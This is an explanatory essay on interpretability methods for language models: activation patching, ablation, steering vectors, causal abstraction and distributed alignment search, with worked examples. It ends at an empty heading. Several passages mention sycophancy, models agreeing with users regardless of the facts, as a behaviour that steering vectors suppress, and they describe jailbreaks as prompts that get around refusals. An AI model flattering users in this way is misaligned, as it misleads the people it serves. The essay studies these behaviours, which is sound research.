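# Changing a Model's Activations to Control Its Reasoning, and What This Shows About How the Model Works

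## Activations, layers and the ways of changing them

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word. Along the way it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations. Anyone with a copy of the model can pause the computation partway, overwrite some of these numbers and let the rest run as usual. This is called an intervention, and it is a standard experiment in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what happens inside neural networks. Interventions are also a way to control a model without retraining it. The right intervention makes a model refuse fewer requests, flatter its user less or solve more problems.

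Changing activations can be used to control a model's reasoning or to explain how it works, and the two uses are easy to confuse. If changing a certain vector makes a model reason differently, that does not show that the reasoning happens in that vector, or that finding the vector is what made the control possible. To see why, one has to know exactly what the experimenter changes.

### The residual stream

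Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts its text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one. In Llama 2 7B, a fairly small model, that vector is a list of 4,096 numbers. It then goes through 32 layers. In each layer, attention heads copy information from the vectors of earlier tokens into the current one, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network of its own, processes each token's vector separately. Neither part replaces the vector. Each adds something to it:

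h(ℓ, t) = h(ℓ−1, t) + attention(ℓ, t) + MLP(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the vector at token position t after layer ℓ; the formula leaves out some rescaling. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum, called the residual stream, as a communication channel that does no processing itself but carries all the information passed between layers. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into one score, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

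Each activation can be identified by its place in the model and its token position. Given a ten-token prompt, Llama 2 7B produces 320 residual-stream vectors, one for each layer and position, plus the outputs of 1,024 attention heads at each position. An experimenter can overwrite any of them.

A layer's output stays in the stream until a later layer removes it, so later layers can read a vector added at layer 12. An MLP typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. By Elhage and colleagues' count, halfway up a 50-layer model, the neurons that have written to the stream outnumber its dimensions by a hundred to one. One activation therefore carries many pieces of information. Its individual numbers may not mean anything on their own, so researchers look for directions and subspaces that each carry one piece.

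### Patching: the Eiffel Tower in a run about the Colosseum

Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) explains the method with an example that uses three runs.

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and save its activations. The model answers "Paris".
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in". The model answers "Rome".
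3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt again, but at one chosen layer and position replace the activation with the saved one from the Eiffel Tower run. The later layers compute as usual with what they now receive.

In symbols, the third run makes the replacement

h(ℓ, t | Colosseum) ← h(ℓ, t | Eiffel Tower)

If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the patched activation carried something that distinguishes the two prompts, and the later layers used it.

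Some patches are guaranteed to change the answer, though, so we learn nothing from the change. Patching the landmark's tokens before the first layer is equivalent to editing the prompt, and patching the final position after the last layer copies over the finished answer. Patching at the layers in between is informative because it shows at which layers patching the landmark's tokens still changes the answer, and from which layer on only patching the final position does.

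The choice of prompts determines what activation patching can find. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the activations for "The Colosseum is in" encode that the sentence is in English, concerns a certain landmark and states a location. Patching from "The Louvre is in" traces the landmark information, while patching from an Italian version of the original sentence traces the language information. Patching does not reveal components that do the same thing in both runs, even if the answer depends heavily on them.

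### Restoring a damaged run and damaging a good one

If the behaviour to explain is the answer "Paris", the Eiffel Tower run is called "clean" and the Colosseum run "corrupted", although nothing is wrong with the Colosseum prompt. The three steps above put a clean activation into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. An experimenter can also put the Colosseum activation into the Eiffel Tower run to test whether the original activation was necessary. Heimersheim and Nanda call the first method denoising and the second noising, and warn that the two are not symmetric.

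Their example is a circuit in which component C depends on A and B. If C needs both, restoring A alone in a damaged run does nothing, because B is still wrong, but damaging A alone in a good run breaks the behaviour. If C needs only one of them, restoring A alone is enough to bring the behaviour back, but damaging A alone does nothing, because B still works. An experimenter who only restores components or only damages them, one at a time, will miss both A and B in one of these circuits.

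Real models contain such backups. When researchers disable certain attention heads, other heads that weren't doing the job before take over part of it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect. A component can therefore be central to the normal computation but seem fairly unimportant when researchers remove it.

Restoring one component can be sufficient to recover a model's output even if that component performs only the last step of the computation. In a hypothetical toy model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's saved value in a damaged run brings back "Prize", even though the earlier activations are still wrong, because that value already contains the result of the earlier steps.

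### Ablation and steering vectors

Ablation removes a component's contribution without putting in another prompt's. For a component with output c, zero ablation sets c ← 0 and mean ablation sets c ← the average of c over many inputs. To remove a single direction, given by a vector u of length one, the experimenter subtracts only the part of the activation that lies along it:

h ← h − (h · u)u

Ablation is less selective than patching. Zeroing an activation in the Colosseum run removes information about the language and the sentence type as well as the landmark, so the loss of any of them could cause a wrong answer. Zero also has no special meaning inside the network, and it may be a value that no ordinary input would produce. In that case, the later layers receive an off-distribution activation, and their response to it is weak evidence of what they normally do.

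A steering vector works by addition. The experimenter picks a vector v and a strength α, and at the chosen layer replaces

h → h + αv

A negative α pushes the other way. The most common way to compute v is to average differences in activations, and Raj (2026) gives an example in *How Far Can You Steer?*. For a behaviour such as sycophancy (agreeing with the user regardless of the facts), researchers take several hundred questions, each with one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't. They record the residual stream at both answers, subtract, and average the differences across questions to get v. They then add v while the model answers new questions.

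This recipe requires labelled examples and a search for a good layer, but no understanding of how the model produces sycophantic answers.

### What the experimenter chooses

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) defines the effect of an intervention as the difference in some metric between the normal run and the altered one. This definition leaves many choices to the researcher, and those choices can change the finding.

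Researchers usually choose the layer and position by searching. Raj tried every layer and found that the best ones for seven behaviours were 11 to 13 of 32 in Llama 2 7B but 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5 7B, so a good layer in one model is a poor guide to another. A search can also overstate the gain, because the best-scoring setting may have been lucky. Raj therefore fixed each setting and tested it on new questions. The probability of the intended answer rose by an average of 0.124, compared with 0.125 on the data used to select the settings.

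The same α can have a weak effect in one layer or model and a strong effect in another, because the size of the residual stream varies. Raj therefore measures strength by dividing the length of the added vector αv by the typical length of h at that layer. Too strong a push damages other abilities, sometimes ones that are not being monitored. Even with settings chosen to keep losses on three protected benchmarks to at most three percentage points, accuracy on GSM8K, an unprotected set of school mathematics problems, fell by about ten points on average, though most of the individual drops were within the noise.

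For patching, a common metric is the logit difference (LD), here the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", on a scale where the damaged run scores 0 and the good run 1:

score = (LD patched − LD damaged) / (LD good − LD damaged)

Suppose the difference is +4 in the Eiffel Tower run, −4 in the Colosseum run and +2 after the patch. The score is 6/8, or 0.75. But if another patch disrupts the computation so much that the model no longer favours either city, the difference is 0 and the score is 0.5. That looks like partial success, even though the patch brought in no information about Paris. For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking both logits separately, although they trust the logit difference more than other metrics. Probabilities are also misleading, because the same increase of 2 in a logit can raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where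 it started.

The way researchers damage a run also affects the results. They can swap in another landmark or add random noise to the landmark's embedding, as causal tracing does to find where a model recalls facts. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods in GPT-2 XL. Noise gave a clear peak at the MLPs around layer 16, but with the swap that peak no longer stood out. Across settings, the peak from noise was two to five times as high as the peak from swapping. They suspect that noise pushes the model off-distribution and breaks its normal workings, in which case noise experiments partly measure how a broken model recovers.

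### Why a random vector has to fail

Adding a large enough vector to a model's activations will change what the model writes, whatever the vector's direction in almost all cases. To test whether a change is due to a particular vector's direction, experimenters repeat the intervention with a random vector of equal size, called a matched random control. Raj did this with 20 random vectors for each of 109 steering settings, and the random vectors' average gain was near zero.

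The random-vector control rules out only the possibility that any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) note in *SteerCheck* that in a space of thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost always nearly at right angles to the learned one, so the control compares the learned vector only with unrelated directions. Vectors of equal length can also disturb a model by different amounts. They therefore scaled every vector until it shifted the model's output on unrelated text by the same amount. They also added a stricter control, using vectors built by the same method from the same pairs of examples, but with the positive member of each pair chosen at random.

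In Qwen3-14B, none of 320 random vectors matched the average effect of the learned vector against sycophancy. Four of the 320 coin-toss vectors exceeded it, so the learned vector missed the threshold that Luo and colleagues had set in advance. All four pointed in much the same direction as the learned vector, so it isn't clear that they count against it. Averaging the effects of the coin-toss vectors would have hidden these four, because coin-toss vectors push with the learned vector about as often as against it and their effects cancel. Raj's shuffled controls also averaged near zero. A learned vector should at least beat a random control, but as Raj says of these results, that doesn't make its direction the model's unique representation of the behaviour.

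### Written steps and unwritten ones

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Each token of this text goes back into the model as input and gets its own activations, which later tokens can draw on through attention. But a model can also take an intermediate step without writing it down.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. VentureBeat's *Anthropic scientists expose how AI actually thinks* describes one experiment in which the model had to complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". A representation of Texas, a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, became active first, and the model then used it to reach "Austin". When the researchers replaced this representation with one of California,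 the model answered "Sacramento". *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) collects similar evidence, including signs in the activations of whether an answer will be correct before the model has written the relevant reasoning, but notes that none of this evidence singles out one privileged layer.

Written steps raise the opposite doubt, that they may not affect the answer. In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) gave Qwen3-4B chains of two to six invented facts to follow and had it state every link. Without changing the text, they then replaced the activations at one stated link with those from a run in which that link had come out differently. The final answer changed to the one implied by the substituted link in 76.9% of cases. As a control, similar to using a random steering vector, they patched the same activations in at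 a random position, which produced that answer in 11.3% of cases.

Editing the written step itself changed the answer in 88.2% of cases. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing overstates how much the answer depends on the stated reasoning. They may be right, but some of the gap between the two methods may arise because the patch, made at layer 8, leaves the original step readable in the layers below.

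### Three claims

A successful intervention invites three claims, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the next.

1. The intervention changes the output. This takes a sensible metric, fresh test data and a matched control, and for many interventions researchers have shown it.
2. The intervention acts through the process that the model normally uses. An added vector can affect several features at once or reach the output by a route that the model does not ordinarily take, which is why Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, accept steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation. To support this claim a researcher has to say what the normal process is and show that interventions on it have the results it predicts; causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes a network, makes that demand exact.
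3. Knowing the process improves control. Barez and colleagues warn that even a mechanism that has passed causal tests does not automatically give reliable control of the behaviour, and the recipe for steering vectors shows that control can come without any known mechanism. The test is a comparison: the same behaviour, controlled once with the help of the mechanism and once by the best method that ignores it.

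## What an intervention can establish in principle

In one sense we already know how a model normally turns its input into an answer, because we have the network's weights and can calculate its outputs from them. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) observe that this complete account gives people no understanding of the principles behind the model's behaviour. They ask when a short algorithm that people can follow is a faithful description of the long computation. Their answer is the strongest case for treating control of a model as a test of whether we understand it.

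### Testing an algorithm by swapping its variables

A program that looks up products in a stored table and one that does long multiplication may agree on every problem, so comparing their answers won't show that they work differently. Causal abstraction therefore also compares how a proposed algorithm and a network respond to changes in their intermediate steps. The researcher writes the algorithm as a set of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and specifies which activations hold each variable. They then change a variable in the algorithm, make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the outputs still match. The more often they match, the stronger the evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

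Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, use a task that makes a good small example. A network receives four objects, and the right answer is "true" if both pairs are equal or both are unequal:

answer = ((x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄))

Suppose the proposed algorithm first works out whether the left pair is equal, stores the result in a variable L, and then compares L with the right pair. With letters for the objects, a swap of L looks like this:

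| Run | Left pair equal (L) | Right pair equal | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base input: A A B C | yes | no | false |
| Source input: D E F F | no | yes | false |
| Base input with L from the source | no | no | true |

The researcher now does the same to the network. They run it on D E F F, save the activations that supposedly hold L, and patch them into the run on A A B C. If the proposal is right, the network should answer "true", even though it answers "false" to each input on its own. A patch that only carried over the answer from D E F F would leave the output at "false" and fail the test.

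Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such swaps that come out as predicted:

IIA = (swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer) / (all swaps tested)

If the network agrees with the algorithm in 940 of 1,000 swaps, the IIA is 0.94. Guessing would score about 0.5 here, because there are only two possible answers.

Swaps can also distinguish between rival proposals, such as that the activations hold L or that they hold a copy of the first object. Suppose the base input is A A B C and the source is D D E F. Both left pairs are equal, so swapping L should change nothing. Swapping the first object would turn the base input into D A B C and change the answer to "true". When Sutter and colleagues trained a small network on this task, the proposal about the first object scored around 50% in every layer. This shows that the method can give a negative result, which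 it must be able to do for a positive result to be informative.

Geiger and colleagues add that researchers can measure and change a network's activations with perfect precision, which nobody can do with a brain, an economy or the weather. A false claim about a network's internal algorithm should therefore be unusually easy to refute.

### Learning which subspace to swap

The example takes for granted that we know which activations hold L. Usually we don't, and L may be spread over many neurons that also carry other information. Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds a location by training. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions, k, and then repeats the following steps over many pairs of inputs:

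1. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and record the activations h(base) and h(source) at that layer.
2. Multiply both by an orthogonal matrix W, which rotates or reflects the activation space without stretching it.
3. Replace the first k coordinates of the rotated base activation with those of the rotated source activation.
4. Rotate the result back and let the network finish its run.
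5. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer after the same swap, and adjust W by gradient descent to make that answer more probable.

In symbols, the activation that goes back into the network is

h′ = Wᵀ [first k coordinates of W h(source); remaining coordinates of W h(base)]

Training changes only W and leaves the network's weights fixed. After training, the first k rotated coordinates define the subspace that behaves most like L. The researcher then measures IIA on held-out pairs.

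The fifth step is a reason for caution because DAS looks for any subspace that produces the predicted outputs, and a subspace could do so by activating a pathway that is normally dormant. Success on new pairs shows that W isn't just overfitted to the training pairs, but the network may still not use this subspace when nobody intervenes.

### Three kinds of causal question

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often make stronger claims than their evidence supports. They measure this gap using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causal questions, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Their running example is a model that refuses harmful requests.

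- **Association.** Do certain activations go together with refusal? If a probe can predict from an activation h whether the model will refuse, then p(refusal | h) differs from p(refusal). Refusal is decodable from that layer. It doesn't follow that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer might influence both h and the refusal.
- **Intervention.** Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? Here the researcher sets h to some value h̃ and compares p(refusal | do(h := h̃)) with the ordinary rate. A difference shows that intervening at this place affects refusal under the conditions tested. It doesn't show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals.
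- **Counterfactual.** A particular jailbreak succeeded. What change to the activations would have made the model refuse that prompt? An answer holds for that one run, and extending it to other prompts takes further assumptions about how the model works.

In Pearl's ladder of causation, evidence about associations doesn't settle questions about interventions, and evidence about interventions doesn't settle questions about counterfactuals. The first claim is plainly right, but the second is less clear for neural networks than for medicine. A doctor can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it, so the doctor has to infer what would have happened otherwise. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed. If the model chooses its words without randomness, the rerun shows what would have happened with that change.

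Joshi and colleagues hold that patching alone isn't enough, because a counterfactual also needs a model of which other factors stay fixed. Their point seems strongest for claims about concepts. To ask what the model would have done "had it judged the request harmful", a researcher must decide which activations make up that judgement and which to leave unchanged. A claim about one specified activation vector leaves much less to decide. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide in transformers.

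### Sufficient, necessary and unique

Joshi and colleagues apply the ladder to several common patterns of argument. In one, researchers find in a patching experiment that changing a set of components S changes the behaviour, and conclude that S is the mechanism for it. The experiment shows that S is sufficient to shift the output, on average, over the prompts tested. Calling S the mechanism also implies that the behaviour would fail without S and that no other set of components would work as well.

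A tiny example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how far apart these can be. The input X is 0 or 1. Two components each copy it, and the output is 1 if either copy is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

This is Heimersheim and Nanda's either-or circuit again. The output depends only on components A and B, and either one is sufficient, so neither is necessary. Joshi and colleagues endorse Heimersheim and Nanda's advice to test components both by restoring and by damaging them, but here both tests would still mislead a researcher who didn't damage A and B together.

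Suppose that adding a steering vector v, scaled by α, to a model's activations h makes the model refuse more often as α grows. Then p(refusal | do(h := h + αv)) varies with α, so v gives control over refusal. This does not establish the further claim people make, that the model "has a refusal variable", meaning an internal quantity that the model itself sets while processing a prompt and that later layers use to determine whether it refuses.

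v could also increase refusals by making every request look dangerous, making the model more cautious about everything, or just making it more likely to open with an apology. A graph of refusals against α could look the same in every case. Joshi and colleagues raise the same doubts, and add that other vectors may work equally well. They would call v a variable of the model only if it still works on different kinds of prompts and its effect is specific to a limited subspace. Ideally, interventions on v would also combine with the rest of the model's computation as causal abstraction requires. These requirements are much stricter than outperforming a random vector of the same size.

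### How often the wording outruns the evidence

Joshi and colleagues also tried to measure the problem in a pilot study, grading 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers by the rung each claim's method reaches and the rung its wording suggests. Of the 185 claims that received both grades, 53.5% had wording that could be read as stronger than the method supports (95% confidence interval about 44% to 63%). The gap was one rung for 41.1% of claims, typically because a paper had described a patching result with words such as "encodes" or "the circuit". It was two rungs for 12.4%, typically because a paper had described a successful probe as showing what the model encodes. Abstracts were no worse than the rest of the papers, so lack of space doesn't explain the gaps.

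These numbers are uncertain. Claude Opus 4.5 did the original grading under human oversight, and seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then regraded the same claims. Their estimates of the share of overstated claims ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. Opus 4.5's figure dropped to 41.9% with a fixed prompt. Agreement on the rung of the wording was 0.56 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the threshold of 0.6 that Joshi and colleagues had set beforehand. Agreement on the rung of the method was 0.66, which met the threshold. The graders also treated "may encode" like "encodes", so authors got no credit for hedging.

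A more basic problem is that the study's terms are defined inconsistently. "Encodes" is classed as a counterfactual claim in the instructions to the graders, but as a claim about association in the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers. By the checklist's definition, a probing paper that says "encodes" has no gap between its claim and its evidence. Interchange interventions also count as interventional evidence in one document and counterfactual evidence in the other.

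The study shows that "encodes" has no settled meaning, even among people trying to settle it, so it helps to look for the experiment behind the word when a paper uses it. The study does not show that half the field's claims are unsupported, and Joshi and colleagues explicitly warn against citing it that way.

### Several explanations of the same network

Even evidence of the right kind may fit more than one explanation. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if only one value of it could have produced the available data. The corresponding question in interpretability is whether only one explanation fits the experimental results.

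Suppose we look for a circuit in the network with two copies of X, A and B. A circuit is a subset of the network's components that reproduces its behaviour when we switch off the rest. A alone, B alone, and the two together all do so perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help us choose between A and B, since they are equally small and play exactly the same role.

Suppose we now use an interchange intervention, giving the network the input 0 but setting A to the value it would have with the input 1. The network outputs 1. The explanation "only B matters" predicts 0, so it is wrong. The same test with A and B swapped rules out "only A matters", which leaves only the circuit containing both. Here, swapping activations distinguishes explanations that comparing outputs could not, as Geiger and colleagues would hope. But we knew in advance where the two pathways were. In a large network,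 where a redundant pathway may operate only in some contexts, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats finding the interventions that separate such pathways as an open problem.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted how many explanations remain valid in networks small enough to search. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Simple logic can compute XOR in several ways. One is to check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true. Another is to check whether the first is true and the second false, or the reverse.

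Méloux and colleagues modeled their searches on the two usual ways of working. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves, and each circuit's neurons could be read as logic gates in 535.8 consistent ways on average. The second is to start from an algorithm and look for it in the network. They tried just two algorithms, and both fitted, with 159 possible placements between them, each with a perfect IIA.

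Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000 and the median number of perfect locations for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one such location.

The totals make the problem look somewhat worse than it is. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm as a rival explanation when it is found in a different place, but in a network with redundant pathways both places may be right, as A and B are. This doesn't account for the two different algorithms that both passed the interchange test.

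It is less clear what this means for language models. Networks that had to learn several logic gates at once allowed fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, so a model that has to learn many tasks may also allow fewer. But when Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why, which seems fair.

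Sparse autoencoders raise the same difficulty. These auxiliary networks rewrite each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers often judge them by how accurately they reconstruct the activation and how few features they need. Joshi and colleagues point out that many different dictionaries can do similarly well on both measures. A good score therefore doesn't show that a dictionary's features are the units the model computes with.

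### When the map does the work

DAS in its usual form only rotates the activation space. The definition of causal abstraction also allows more flexible maps between activations and variables, and there is evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways that a rotation can't isolate. But Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map is allowed, then under fairly mild conditions every algorithm that solves the task fits, with perfect IIA, every network that solves it.

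The argument depends mainly on two of the conditions. Each layer must keep enough information to tell all inputs apart, and each possible answer must have some activation at that layer that makes the network give it. Roughly, when a swap mixes coordinates from two runs, the mixture still identifies both inputs, so the map back into activation space can send it to an activation that produces whatever answer the algorithm specifies. The algorithm is then in the map, and the network contributes only a code for its inputs and a way of giving an answer.

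Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training can find such a map, since a proof that one exists doesn't show that it can. They used a standard test sentence in which two friends, Juana and Kristi, find a mango, and the model has to continue "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. The models came from Pythia, a family of language models released with versions from many points in training. With a flexible non-linear map, Sutter and colleagues reached an IIA of 100% on untrained Pythia models, whose weights were random. They also aligned the algorithm, though less well, with fully trained models that were too small to do the task.

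The choice of map also affected where a variable appeared to be. In the network trained on pairs of objects, the equality variables were much harder to find with rotations in the third layer than in the earlier ones, but non-linear maps gave close to perfect scores in every layer.

The natural reply is to restrict the maps, and Sutter and colleagues accept that their proof no longer holds if only linear maps are allowed. Their results also give the restriction some support. In a Pythia model with 410 million parameters, a complex map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model had learned the task. The linear map's score rose roughly in step with the model's ability, as one would want from a method that measures something about the model.

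They lack a principled reason to stop at linear maps. If a network stores a variable non-linearly, linear maps will miss it, but if we allow more complex maps until we find the variable, we may be putting it there ourselves. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. They lean towards linear representations in the Pythia case but say they can't formally justify the preference, and they suggest deciding case by case.

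Testing a map on material that differs from its training data in a relevant way can help expose faulty maps, though it doesn't settle which maps are right. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, the IIA was low. A map that had found the model's general way of tracking names should have done better.

The other check is to repeat the whole analysis on networks with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and got apparent brain responses from a standard analysis. Its proposed test counts how many of B randomised networks score at least as well as the real one:

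p = (1 + number of randomised networks scoring at least as high) / (B + 1)

In one trial, probes predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance at every layer of BERT, an older language model. But the test could not distinguish these probes from ones trained on 100 randomised copies of BERT at any layer. A flexible map that scores 100% on random Pythia models would fail in the same way, because a trained model can't score higher.

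Neither check makes an explanation unique, and restricting the map doesn't either. Méloux and colleagues assigned each variable to a set of whole neurons, which is stricter than allowing any rotated subspace, and still found 159 perfect fits. Restricting the map prevents the researcher from building the algorithm into it, but doesn't help when the network itself fits several algorithms.

### Making a difference and explaining how

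Philosophers of science distinguish between knowing that a cause makes a difference and knowing how it produces its effect. Someone can know that a switch controls a lamp without knowing anything about the wiring. An intervention shows directly that changing one thing changes another, but explaining how requires an account of the steps in between.

Causal abstraction tries to explain how a model computes its output by combining evidence about what individual interventions change. It requires interventions to have the predicted effect on each intermediate variable of a proposed algorithm, as well as on the output. An algorithm that passes therefore describes a series of causal steps in a known order, whereas a steering vector with one measured effect shows only that one change to the activations produces that effect.

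However, the chain is only as detailed as the algorithm. If the network in the example passes the test for L, we know that it computes whether the left pair is equal and uses the result, but not how it computes this. It might subtract one object from the other and check for zero, or compare them one coordinate at a time. Philosophers of mind have long raised this objection, arguing that different physical systems can carry out the same computation. If so, finding the computation doesn't tell us how a particular system carries it out.

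That may not matter much for explanation. Geiger and colleagues compare their project with the study of the mind, where the neuroscientist David Marr placed an algorithmic level between the biochemistry of the brain and observable behaviour. A description at that level is useful because it leaves out detail and captures what all implementations of the algorithm have in common.

Knowing a network's algorithm may not be enough to predict whether an edit will control it, because the algorithm doesn't specify where the network stores L or how many copies it keeps. Two networks may run the same algorithm but store L in different places, so a vector taken from one does nothing in the other. A single network may also store L twice, so an edit to one copy will fail whenever the network uses the other.

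The surviving explanations may not be real rivals. Méloux and colleagues mention the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. No experiment could distinguish them, and physicists use both. Some researchers similarly say that an explanation of a neural network only has to be useful. Joshi and colleagues answer that passing current tests is weak evidence that an explanation will hold in new cases, unless the tests have ruled out the explanations that would fail there.

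They use the example of two iron filings, one magnetised. Looking at the filings, weighing them or picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Explanations of a network that have agreed under every intervention so far may be like the two versions of mechanics or like the filings. If they are like the filings, the difference will show up when somebody tries a new kind of intervention, or uses an old one on a new kind of prompt.

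## Constructed cases in which control succeeds without the supposed mechanism

Distributed alignment search (DAS) can find a subspace that the network doesn't ordinarily use. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) built a network small enough that they could work out by hand how this can happen. They then found what they take to be the same effect in a real language model.

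### A network with three hidden units

The network takes in a number x and returns the same number. In between are three hidden units, whose values form a vector h:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit copies the input, but its output weight is zero, so changing the unit does not affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call such a unit causally disconnected. They call the second unit dormant because it has an output weight of 2 but is zero for every input. Only the third unit carries the input to the output.

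Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in activations from a run on x′ = 5. Swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Swapping the first unit gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. Swapping the second changes nothing, because it is zero in both runs.

Now swap along the diagonal between the first two units, v = (1, 1, 0)/√2. The patch measures how far apart the two runs are along v and moves the activation by that amount along v:

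patched h = (1, 0, 1) + (5/√2 − 1/√2) · (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1)

output = 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5

The output is exactly what it would be if we had swapped the third unit, although the third unit still holds 1. Neither of the units we changed normally affects the output.

The trick is that the patch uses v twice, once to measure and once to write. The difference it measures comes entirely from the first unit, which varies with the input but has no effect. It then writes half of that difference into the second unit, which has an effect but never varies. More generally, if v makes an angle θ with the first unit's axis, the second unit changes by

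(x′ − x) · cos θ · sin θ

This is largest at 45 degrees, where it equals half the difference, and the output weight of 2 restores the full difference. So a search for directions with large effects will tend towards an equal mix of a disconnected direction and a dormant one.

### The same pattern in GPT-2

GPT-2 Small can complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had already traced how it does this. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal to the residual stream that depends on whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 read this signal, attend to the other name and copy it. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups, but they found that it contributed little.

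Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in the activation space of that MLP's 3,072 hidden neurons and another in the residual stream just after layer 8, both at the last token. They patched between sentences that differed only in the order of the names, so a successful patch makes the model prefer the repeated, wrong name. They tested the directions on sentences with names, objects, places and a pattern that they had not used to learn them, so overfitting to particular sentences can't explain the results.

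Their main measure is the share of the logit difference between the right and wrong names that the patch removes:

reduction = 1 − (LD patched / LD normal)

At 0% the patch has no effect, at 100% the model has no preference between the names, and at 200% the preference is fully reversed. A second measure was how often the model's answer flipped to the wrong name.

| What the patch replaces | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
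|---|---|---|
| Whole layer 8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Causally connected part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Connected part of that direction | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Replacing the MLP activation along a single direction removed nearly half of the model's preference for the right name, even though replacing the whole activation made the model slightly more confident in that name.

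To see why, Makelov and colleagues split the learned direction into two parts. The MLP's output matrix turns 3,072 neuron values into 768 numbers for the residual stream, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity never leave the MLP. The part of the learned direction that lies in those dimensions, the disconnected part, has no effect by itself. Yet when they removed it and patched only along the connected part, the effect fell from 46.7% to 13.5%. The disconnected part supplied most of the difference between the two sentences, as the first unit does in the toy network. The two parts had lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the predicted equal mix.

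The direction in the residual stream passed the same test, keeping nearly all of its effect. "Connected" has a looser meaning here because every direction in the stream can affect some later component, so Makelov and colleagues counted as connected only what three of the name-copying heads can read. They also calculated, without any search, the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive. Its cosine similarity to the learned direction was 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions and 1 for identical ones.

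In one place DAS found a direction that the model uses, and in another it found a doubtful one. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because everything that earlier layers have computed at a position must pass through it. An MLP is a side branch that the real signal can bypass.

Another of their experiments gives stronger evidence. They ran DAS on the neurons of an MLP with random weights, scaled to give outputs of the usual size. They left the real MLP in place so that the model would keep working, and added only the difference that the patch made to the random MLP's output. The resulting direction reduced the logit difference by more than the original one. Random weights contain no learned information about names, so the success of the patch depended on where the MLP sits in the model and not on what training had stored in its weights.

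### Whether "illusion" is the right word

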